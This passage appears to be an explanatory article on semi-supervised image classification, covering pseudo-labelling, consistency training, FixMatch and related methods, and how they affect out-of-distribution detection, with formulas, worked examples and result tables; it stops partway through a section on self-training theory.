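# Pseudo-labelling and consistency regularisation in semi-supervised learning, and their effect on out-of-distribution detection

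## What do semi-supervised learning and out-of-distribution detection each try to do?

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that belong to none of the classes the model learned, so that the system using the model can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The two fields developed largely separately, but both apply to any image classifier that is trained with few labels and then used on images that include classes those labels don't cover.

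Researchers usually judge a semi-supervised method by its accuracy, the share of test images from the known classes that it labels correctly. The dominant methods, of which FixMatch is the best known, have the network label the unlabelled images itself and train it to give the same labels when those images are heavily distorted. This can raise accuracy a great deal, but high accuracy does not show that the network can detect an image that belongs to none of its classes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car for the European market that meets a Chinese traffic sign. Its classifier has labels only for European signs, so it will label the Chinese sign as one of them.

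### Classifiers, logits and losses

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and picks one class from a fixed list, the known classes. A neural network does this in stages. Its layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the features, and a final layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit. For class i the logit is

zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

where f is the list of features and wᵢ and bᵢ are weights that the network learned in training. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

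pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The pᵢ are all positive and sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the network's confidence. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the actual chance of being right. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

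Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and a prediction p it is

H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

When the target puts all its probability on one class, as a human label does, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a single prediction is, without using a target. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which with three classes gives log 3, about 1.10.

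### Learning from unlabelled images

A semi-supervised learner has a labelled set of images with their classes and an unlabelled pool of images alone. Labelling takes human time, sometimes an expert's, while collecting images often takes little effort. But an unlabelled image has no label to put into the cross-entropy formula. It adds only a little information about where images tend to lie, and the learner needs some assumption to connect that information with the classes.

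Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, call the cluster assumption the key to success in semi-supervised learning. On this assumption, points in the same cluster tend to share a class, so the boundary between two classes should run through a region with little data. Suppose a learner has one labelled photograph of a cat and one of a dog, represented as points on a plane. From these alone, it might put the boundary halfway between them. Now add a thousand unlabelled points that form two clouds, one of which is cut by the halfway line. Under the cluster assumption, the learner should move the line into the gap between the clouds. This separates the species using only two labels if each cloud is one species, but it makes the classifier worse if the clouds reflect some other difference, such as whether the photographs were taken indoors or outdoors.

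A learner can act on this assumption even if it isn't written into the algorithm. In *self-learning*, which goes back to the 1960s, a classifier retrains on its own predictions. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) points out that the effect depends on which learner is retrained. A learner that only minimises its errors gains nothing from the unlabelled data, because its predictions already match the labels it gave those points. But one that keeps its boundary as far as possible from every point will move the boundary away from the unlabelled points too, into the gap.

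All of this concerns the boundaries between known classes and sets no outer limit on any class. The "dog" region starts at the boundary with the "cat" region and extends without limit, and the classifier labels everything in it a dog.

### Inputs outside the known classes

An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the known classes and resembles the labelled data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, belongs to none of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of benchmarks, gives the example of a photograph of a car, which is OOD for a classifier of animals. A blurred photograph of a dog still belongs to a known class, and only its appearance has changed. Researchers call this covariate shift, and an ideal classifier should still classify the photograph as a dog.

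OOD inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes in meaning and appearance. These are called near-OOD, and inputs that are plainly different are called far-OOD. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count as near-OOD the images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of the same sort, and from Tiny ImageNet, another set of object photographs. Their far-OOD group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface textures and scenes (Places365). They first removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes, since a detector would be right to accept them.

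The distinction is looser for ImageNet, whose standard version has a thousand classes. Similarity in meaning is hard to define across so many classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Low scores on near-OOD data therefore partly result from this sorting. The grouping is still in use, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

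A softmax classifier has no natural way to reject any of these images. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes for any input, with no entry for "none of them". It could in principle indicate that an image is unfamiliar by spreading the probability evenly, but the training loss on known classes doesn't train it to do so. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

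The gap between two logits is (w₁ − w₂) · f + (b₁ − b₂), which keeps growing as the features f move away from the boundary between the two classes. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. An odd image whose features are far out on the dog side of the boundary between cats and dogs therefore gets a higher confidence than an ordinary dog image near that boundary. Distance from the boundary is a sensible way to choose between two known classes, but a poor way to tell whether an image belongs to either of them.

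### The main detection scores

Most detectors compute a single number from the trained network, the detection score S(x), and compare it with a threshold. In the usual form of the rule, given in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a high score means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts it as ID if S(x) is at or above the threshold and rejects it as OOD otherwise.

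Three of the scores need nothing beyond the logits.

- Maximum softmax probability: S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ. This is plain confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline.
- Maximum logit: S(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.
- Energy: E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with S(x) = −E(x), so that familiar inputs have low energy. It comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

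A few made-up logits for a three-class network bring out how they differ.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.00 |
| (4, −6, −6) | 0.9999 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.5000 | 10 | 10.69 |

The logits in the second row are those in the first minus 6. The softmax probabilities are identical, but the energy rises from −10 to −4. Liu and colleagues write the relation as log maxᵢ pᵢ = E(x) + maxᵢ zᵢ. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, which push the sum in opposite directions, and shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. In their real example, the same network classified a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

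The third row shows the opposite failure. Two classes fit equally well, as when a photograph clearly shows a terrier but the breed is in doubt. Confidence falls to one half, and a detector that relies on it may reject an ordinary dog. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit because softmax probability is spread across similar classes in datasets that have hundreds of them.

Other scores go back one layer and measure distance between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data, along with a covariance matrix C that all the classes share, and take

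S(x) = maxᵢ [ −(f − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μᵢ) ]

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The matrix C rescales the space so that distance counts for less in directions where the features vary a lot. An input is familiar if it is close to at least one class mean, regardless of its distance from any boundary.

The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption statistically on real features and rejected it. They instead scale every feature vector to length 1, u = f/‖f‖, and score an image by its negative distance to the k-th nearest training image, S(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖. Scaling also helps the older Mahalanobis score, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on a version with this scaling. Both distances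 need reference images from the known classes, but a semi-supervised learner has few images whose class is certain. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on CIFAR-10, and some semi-supervised experiments have fewer than 50 labelled images in total.

### Measuring a detector

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs a detector accepts against the share of outliers it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random outlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

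If four ID images have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers have scores of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.55, there are 12 pairs of an ID image and an outlier. The image at 0.99 scores higher than all three outliers, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than two, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than one. Eight of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Because only the order matters, confidence can be far too high on outliers and still detect them fairly well, provided it is higher still on familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.90 on the same noise that their digit classifier had labelled with 91% confidence.

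A working system needs a single threshold, and a common choice is the one that lets 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is the share of outliers that also pass at that threshold, so lower is better. This definition treats ID inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs a detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

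Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, although this strongly affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose a stream of 10,000 images contains 100 outliers, and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It catches 70 of the outliers but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, which is 495. Only 70 of its 565 alarms are real, or about one in eight. If half the stream were outliers, the same detector would raise 3,750 alarms, and 3,500 would be real. Krumpl and colleagues stress that nobody knows the share of outliers in advance in deployment.

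An FPR95 of 30% is realistic for an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of outliers and measured an average FPR95 of 51% with softmax confidence and 33% with energy. AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and on the texture images energy had a better FPR95 but a lower AUROC (0.852 against 0.885). The benefit of using the maximum logit depends more on the size of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it had almost no advantage over softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.902 against 0.901, but it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

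A distance score can work well on one kind of outlier and poorly on another. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of the house-number images and 84% of the scenes, while their own nearest-neighbour distance missed 28% and 48%. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best overall. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a training method helps or harms detection without knowing which score and which outliers were used to test it.

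### Clean and contaminated pools

In semi-supervised learning, outliers may already be in the training data, a complication that ordinary detection research can mostly ignore. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021) point out in *OpenMatch* that most semi-supervised methods assume the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same classes. Researchers can ensure this in experiments by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels, but unlabelled images gathered from the web or a camera may include other classes. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, call learning from unlabelled data with extra classes *open-set* semi-supervised learning, and the standard version *closed-set*.

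How to interpret a detection result depends on what the unlabelled pool contains and which outliers are in the test. *SSB* (Fan, Kukleva and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the known classes from "seen" outliers, which are in the unlabelled pool, and "unseen" outliers, which appear only at test time. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the six animal classes are known, the four vehicle classes are seen outliers, and the unseen outliers come from other datasets. The three possible situations are therefore a clean pool, a pool with outliers tested on seen outliers, and a pool with outliers tested on unseen ones.

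| Situation | Unlabelled pool | Outliers at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pool | Animals | Vehicles, house numbers, scenes |
| Contaminated pool, seen outliers | Animals and vehicles | New photographs of vehicles |
| Contaminated pool, unseen outliers | Animals and vehicles | House numbers, scenes |

If the unlabelled pool is clean, the network has not trained on any outliers, and its response to one depends on what it learned about animals. A contaminated pool could help or hurt outlier detection. The network might learn what vehicles look like, which could help it distinguish them from animals, but it may also label some vehicles as horses and train on those labels.

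Detecting outliers seen in training does not guarantee detecting unseen ones. In the first release of OpenOOD, some methods trained on outliers whose classes overlapped with those in the test. Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification, and the newer release forbids it. In a contaminated pool, no label marks the vehicles as outliers, so the effect is weaker, but the network has still trained on them. Fan and colleagues give the average AUROC over seen and unseen outliers as their main result and report the two separately in an appendix. The separate figures are more informative because an average of 0.80 could come from 0.80 on both or from 0.95 on vehicles and 0.65 on unseen outliers.

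## How does a network learn from images that have no labels?

An unlabelled image can affect training only through a part of the loss that needs no human label. The two main approaches are pseudo-labelling, which uses the network's own prediction as a training target, and consistency regularisation, which penalises the network for giving different predictions on altered versions of the same image. FixMatch combines the two in one short formula and takes nearly every part of it from earlier methods.

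### Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels

*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) explains why ordinary training gains nothing from an unlabelled image. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. An unlabelled image could belong to any of the known classes, so training would use the logarithm of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1 and its logarithm is always 0, whatever the network's weights are, so the image has no effect on training.

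Grandvalet and Bengio therefore assumed that the classes overlap little, so that most images should have one clear answer. They added the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled images to the loss:

L = Σ H(y, p(x)) + λ Σ H(p(u))

Here x is a labelled image with label y, u is an unlabelled image, and p(x) and p(u) are the network's predictions. H is the cross-entropy when it has two arguments and the entropy of a prediction when it has one, and λ is the weight given to the unlabelled images.

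With two classes, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.69, and (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.33. A boundary that cuts through a dense cloud of images leaves many predictions near 0.5, so the total entropy falls when the boundary moves into a gap between clouds. Adding entropy to the loss therefore encodes the cluster assumption. But a network can also lower the entropy without moving the boundary, by scaling up every logit, which widens the differences between them. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the entropy near the boundary from becoming too small and so favours a boundary where there is little data.

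They tested the idea on artificial data with two classes in 50 dimensions, using 50 to 200 labelled points and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The average error was 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled points, 14.1% with the entropy term and 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. In another test, they ran the true boundary through the middle of each cluster, which breaks the cluster assumption. Cross-validation on the labelled points then gave a λ close to zero, and the unlabelled points did almost no harm. Four labels per class are too few to tune λ this way.

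Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, got a similar effect from a simpler rule. For each unlabelled image, the training code takes the class with the highest probability and treats it as the true label, choosing again at every update of the weights. With n labelled and n′ unlabelled images in a batch, the small set of images used for one update, the loss is in essence

L = (1/n) Σ H(y, p(x)) + α(t) · (1/n′) Σ H(ŷ, p(u)), where ŷ = arg maxᵢ pᵢ(u)

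The weight α(t) stays at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), then rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600. Lee considered this schedule very important because too high a weight disturbs learning even from the labelled images, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled ones.

Lee called pseudo-labelling equivalent to entropy minimisation, because a target that puts all its probability on one class also pushes predictions towards certainty. In his experiment on handwritten digits with 600 labels, the average entropy on the unlabelled images fell from 0.035 to 0.007, and the test error fell from 8.6% to 5.0%.

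The two losses differ, though. With two classes and a top probability of p, the pseudo-label loss pushes the logits apart with a strength of 1 − p. That push is strongest at p = 0.5, where the network rates both classes equally likely and the entropy loss exerts no push. Lee used every unlabelled image, however low the network's confidence. Later versions of pseudo-labelling discard labels below a confidence threshold, which removes the cases where the push is strongest and the label least reliable.

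### Consistency training

A pseudo-label on an unaltered image only repeats the network's own prediction. Consistency training adds some knowledge from outside the network, for example that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when shifted by a few pixels.

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, called a simple version of this the Π-model. It passes each image through the network twice. Both passes use the same mirroring, but each has its own random shift and its own dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. The two predictions z and z̃ therefore differ. For C classes and a batch of N images, the loss is

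L = labelled cross-entropy + w(t) · (1/(CN)) Σ ‖z − z̃‖²

Suppose the two predictions for an image are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The squared differences add up to 0.06, and dividing by the number of classes, three, gives a loss of 0.02. The loss is above zero even though both predictions favour the same class, because it compares all the probabilities.

A network can be perfectly consistent without learning to classify images if it gives the same answer for every one. Laine and Aila therefore started w(t), the weight on the consistency loss, at zero and raised it over 80 epochs, so that the labelled images dominated training at first. When they raised it too quickly, the network easily got stuck without learning a meaningful classification.

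Each target in the Π-model comes from a single noisy pass. Temporal ensembling, which Laine and Aila proposed in the same paper, replaces it with an average over many epochs. After epoch t, the training code updates a stored prediction Z for every image and corrects for the fact that Z started at zero:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z, and z̃ = Z / (1 − αᵗ)

If α is 0.6, the stored value after one epoch is 0.4z, and dividing by 1 − 0.6 restores z. The average is less noisy than a single prediction. Each image needs only one pass per epoch, which makes training about twice as fast, but the code has to store a row of probabilities for every image.

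These targets change only once per epoch, so on a large dataset the network trains for a long time against old predictions. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, solved this by averaging the network's weights instead of its predictions. They kept a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights θ′ follow the weights θ of the network in training, the student:

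θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

L = labelled cross-entropy + w(t) · average of ‖f(x, θ′, η′) − f(x, θ, η)‖²

Here f is the network's output, and η and η′ are the random noise and augmentation in each pass. The teacher now improves after every step. Tarvainen and Valpola used α = 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later, which averages the student's weights over roughly the last 100 and 1,000 steps. They started with the shorter average because the student improves quickly at first, and a longer one would make the teacher lag behind. On house numbers with 250 labels, the error fell from 9.7% with their Π-model to 4.4%. The method still needed either augmentation or dropout to work passably.

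Mean Teacher improves the target, whereas virtual adversarial training improves the alteration. Training with random noise can leave a network very sensitive to a small change in one particular direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for that direction. For each image, they search for the change r of length at most ε that moves the prediction furthest, and they penalise the movement:

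r* = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises D(p(x), p(x + r))

L = labelled cross-entropy + α · average of D(p(x), p(x + r*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ), which is zero when the two predictions are identical. Computing it requires no labels, so the average includes both labelled and unlabelled images.

To find r*, Miyato and colleagues take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient of D there and scale it to length ε. They step away from r = 0 first because the two predictions are identical at that point, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. One such gradient computation was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 18.6% with random changes and 14.9% with worst-case ones. On a larger network, adding an entropy term to the consistency loss lowered the error from 14.2% to 13.2%.

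### MixMatch, UDA and ReMixMatch

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) combined consistency and entropy minimisation with a technique called MixUp. Its code makes two slightly altered versions of each unlabelled image, averages the two predictions and sharpens the result. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The paper sets T = 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, so an average of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

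MixUp then blends pairs of images along with their labels. A blend of 80% cat photograph and 20% dog photograph gets the target 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. MixMatch blends labelled and unlabelled images, and its loss on the unlabelled part is the squared difference between the blended target and the prediction. Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error because it has an upper limit, so a badly wrong target does less damage than it would with cross-entropy.

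With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, removing sharpening raised MixMatch's error from 11.8% to 27.8%, and removing MixUp instead raised it to 39.1%. Averaging the weights, as Mean Teacher does, made the results slightly worse.

MixMatch altered its images only by flipping and cropping. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) argued that the quality of the alterations was crucial. Their method, UDA, uses the heavy distortions that work best in ordinary supervised training. It computes a target from a lightly altered image, sharpens that target, and trains the network to match it on a heavily distorted version of the same image. It uses only images whose top predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

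Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with a graph. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes an image's class, one label is enough for a whole connected group. The method fails on a new image only when no labelled image falls in its group. With m labelled images, the probability of this is

Σ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ

where Pᵢ is the probability that a labelled image falls in group i. With 100 equally likely groups and 40 labels, this is 0.67. If stronger augmentation merges them into 10 groups, it falls to 0.015. The argument depends heavily on its assumption, because a distortion that made a dog look like a cat would join two groups that ought to stay apart.

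In *ReMixMatch*, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report that MixMatch failed to converge when they trained it with heavily distorted images. They suspected the averaging step, because predictions on heavily distorted versions of an image can differ so much that their average means little. They instead took the target from one lightly altered version and used it for eight heavily distorted ones, a method they called augmentation anchoring. This change also let them replace the squared error with cross-entropy and keep training stable.

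ReMixMatch also corrects a network that predicts some classes too often. Its distribution alignment step multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share among the labelled images, divides it by the network's average prediction for that class over the last 128 batches, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three classes are equally common among the labelled images and the network's average prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a prediction of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) becomes (0.35, 0.47, 0.18), which makes the second class the most likely instead of the first. The correction only makes sense if the unlabelled images have roughly the same mix of classes as the labelled ones.

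### FixMatch step by step

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of these techniques. It uses no MixUp, sharpening or distribution alignment, and it does not gradually increase the weight of the unlabelled loss. The most similar method is UDA, though *DoubleMatch* (2022), a later extension of FixMatch, describes FixMatch as slightly simpler. FixMatch treats each unlabelled image u as follows.

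1. Make a weakly augmented version a(u), the weak view.
2. Run the network on the weak view to get a prediction q.
3. Compare the highest probability in q with the threshold τ. If it is lower, the image contributes zero to the loss at this step.
4. Otherwise, take the most probable class as a hard label q̂, with all the probability on that class.
5. Make a strongly augmented version A(u), the strong view, and run the network on it.
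6. Compute the cross-entropy between q̂ and the new prediction. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the class q̂.

The code averages this loss over the unlabelled batch, multiplies it by a weight λ and adds the ordinary loss on the labelled images. With B labelled and μB unlabelled images in a batch, the full formula is

L = (1/B) Σ H(y, p(a(x))) + λ · (1/(μB)) Σ 𝟙(max q ≥ τ) · H(q̂, p(A(u)))

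The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In pseudocode, with the standard settings for small images:

```
repeat 1,048,576 times:
    x, y  = 64 labelled images and their labels
    u     = 448 unlabelled images
    loss_labelled = mean( cross_entropy(y, p(weak(x))) )

    q     = p(weak(u))             # a fixed target, no gradient
    label = argmax(q)              # one per image
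    keep  = (max(q) >= 0.95)       # 1 or 0 per image
    loss_unlabelled = mean( keep * cross_entropy(label, p(strong(u))) )

    adjust the weights to reduce loss_labelled + 1.0 * loss_unlabelled
    update the moving average of the weights
```

Sohn and colleagues used nearly identical settings for all their small-image datasets, however many labels there were, and different ones for ImageNet.

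| Setting | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 | ImageNet with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Labelled images per step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Unlabelled images per step | 448 (μ = 7) | 5,120 (μ = 5) |
| Weight of the unlabelled loss λ | 1 | 10 |
| Length of training | 2²⁰ steps, about 1.05 million | 300 passes through the images |
| Initial learning rate | 0.03 | 0.4 |
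| Weight decay | 0.0005 (0.001 on CIFAR-100) | 0.0003 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the unlabelled pool is the whole training set of 50,000 images, including the labelled ones with their labels removed. Over a full run, the network trains on each unlabelled image about 9,400 times. If there are only 40 labelled images, it trains on each of them about 1.7 million times.

FixMatch keeps a moving average of the network's weights, as Mean Teacher does, with a decay of 0.999 on ImageNet. But it takes its pseudo-labels from the current network and uses the averaged weights only for the final evaluation.

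A made-up batch of three unlabelled images shows how the loss behaves at a threshold of 0.95.

| Image | Weak-view confidence | Used? | Strong-view probability of the same class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.60 | −log 0.60 = 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.80 | No | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.90 | −log 0.90 = 0.11 |

The mean is 0.21 because the formula divides by all three images, not just the two that passed. Few images reach the threshold early in training, so dividing by all of them keeps the unlabelled loss small until the network becomes more confident. FixMatch therefore does not need the slow ramp-up that Lee, and Laine and Aila, needed.

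Most of what the network learns from image 1 comes from the strong view. If the code had applied the pseudo-label to the weak view instead, the loss would have been −log 0.97, or 0.03. No image that passes a threshold of 0.95 could then have a loss above about 0.05, so the network would learn almost nothing from the images with the most reliable labels. The strong view is harder to classify, so the network can learn more from the same label.

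The formula does not check whether an image belongs to any known class. It filters the training data by applying a threshold to the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline score for out-of-distribution detection. If an animal classifier gives a photograph of a truck a 0.97 probability of being a horse, the photograph passes the threshold, and the network is trained to classify heavily distorted versions of it as a horse too.

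### What weak and strong augmentation do to an image

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Weak augmentation mirrors it left to right half the time and shifts it by up to four pixels (12.5%) in each direction, but leaves it otherwise unchanged. Sohn and colleagues left out the mirroring for the house numbers in SVHN.

Strong augmentation changes the image much more. RandAugment, one of two versions that Sohn and colleagues tried, picks operations at random from a list of 14 and gives each a random strength. It can rotate the horse by up to 30 degrees, slant it, move it sideways by almost ten pixels, remove nearly all the colour, darken the picture until it is almost black, or invert its brightest pixels. Cutout then covers a random square with plain grey, which might hide the horse's head.

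The alternative, CTAugment, comes from ReMixMatch and adjusts the distortion strengths during training. It applies random distortions to labelled images and records how closely the network's predictions still match the labels. It then distorts the unlabelled images using only strengths at which the predictions matched well. CTAugment needs very few labels, unlike the older AutoAugment, which searches for good distortions by training many models on thousands of labelled images.

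Researchers disagree about whether these distorted images fall within the data distribution. Xie and colleagues assume in their graph argument that the images could plausibly have come from the unlabelled pool. Sohn and colleagues write that the images are almost certainly outside the data distribution, and that this helps. If they are right, FixMatch trains a network to give definite class labels to images that look quite unlike its normal inputs. A distorted horse should get a definite label because it still belongs to a known class, but the loss includes no examples of unusual images that the network should refuse to classify.

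### Which parts of FixMatch are essential?

Sohn and colleagues tested the parts of FixMatch by changing them and retraining. They used a single set of 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, on which the standard version had an error of 4.84%. Results with 250 labels varied by about 0.3 percentage points depending on which images were labelled, so smaller differences in a single run mean little.

The network needed both a weakly and a strongly augmented view of each image. When it also had to label strongly augmented images, training diverged early. When it labelled unaugmented images, it overfitted to its own pseudo-labels. With weak augmentation for both views, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, little better than chance for ten classes.

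The kind of distortion mattered too. Leaving out Cutout raised the error to 6.15%, and so did using Cutout alone. Sohn and colleagues also replaced the image operations with methods that work on any type of data. The average error over five sets of 250 labels rose from 5.1% to 11.0% with a form of MixUp, and to 32.3% with the worst-case changes used in virtual adversarial training. FixMatch therefore depends on human knowledge of which distortions don't change a photograph's class, and that knowledge doesn't automatically apply to sound or text.

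The threshold had a smaller effect.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images that pass at the end of training | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.09% |
| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 96.4% | 2.3% | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.05% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Their results at low confidence thresholds are consistent with this, as the error there is up to 1.6 points higher. Above 0.9, however, the share of wrong labels almost halves without any gain in accuracy, and the differences in test error are too small to rank the settings. By the end of training, the standard threshold excludes only about 2% of the 50,000 unlabelled images, and about 1,700 pass with a wrong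 label. Training on wrong labels can reinforce the network's errors, a problem called confirmation bias.

With a threshold, sharpened probabilities worked about as well as hard labels, but they add another setting to tune.

Sohn and colleagues single out weight decay and the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, as the most important and most neglected design choices. A weight decay ten times too large or too small could raise the error by ten percentage points or more. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error from 4.84% to 21.97%, and at 0.999 the network hardly learned. With the Adam optimiser, the error was 5.37% at the best learning rate but 13.9% or more at a rate about seven times higher. These effects are larger than many of the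 differences between published methods, so it is hard to trust a comparison of methods that ran in different code.

Some parts that FixMatch left out are still useful when labels are very scarce. Adding distribution alignment complicates the method only slightly, and on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class it cut the error from 50.0% to 40.1%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without distribution alignment.

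## Why does training on its own guesses help, and when do the errors take over?

A network that trains on pseudo-labels is learning from its own predictions, so it is not obvious why it should become more accurate. The extra information comes from augmentation, which reflects human knowledge of which distortions leave an image's class unchanged. One theory explains how this corrects wrong labels in terms of how the images of a class are connected, and another in terms of which features the network learns.

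### How correct labels spread through a class

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simplified version of self-training. One classifier gives every unlabelled image a pseudo-label. A second learns to match those labels, with a penalty for changing its answer when an image is augmented. Two images are neighbours if augmentation can turn both into nearly the same picture.

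The main assumption is *expansion*, which means that any small group of images within a class has many neighbours. Let V be a group of images from class i, let N(V) be that group together with all its neighbours, and let Pᵢ be the share of the class that a group makes up. For every V up to a certain size,

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c · Pᵢ(V), 1)

where c is the expansion factor.

Suppose a class consists of 100 dog photographs, and the first classifier labels 80 of them "dog" and 20 "cat". Let c be 5, so any group of up to 20 photographs has a neighbourhood at least five times its size. The neighbourhood of the 20 mislabelled photographs then includes all the other 80. A perfectly consistent classifier gives neighbours the same label, and chains of neighbours connect the whole class, so it must give all 100 photographs the same label. Labelling them all "dog" contradicts only 20 pseudo-labels, while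 "cat" would contradict 80, so "dog" is the consistent labelling that best fits the pseudo-labels, and the error falls from 20% to zero.

The theorem covers less tidy cases and guarantees less. It has four conditions:

- Every image belongs to exactly one of the known classes.
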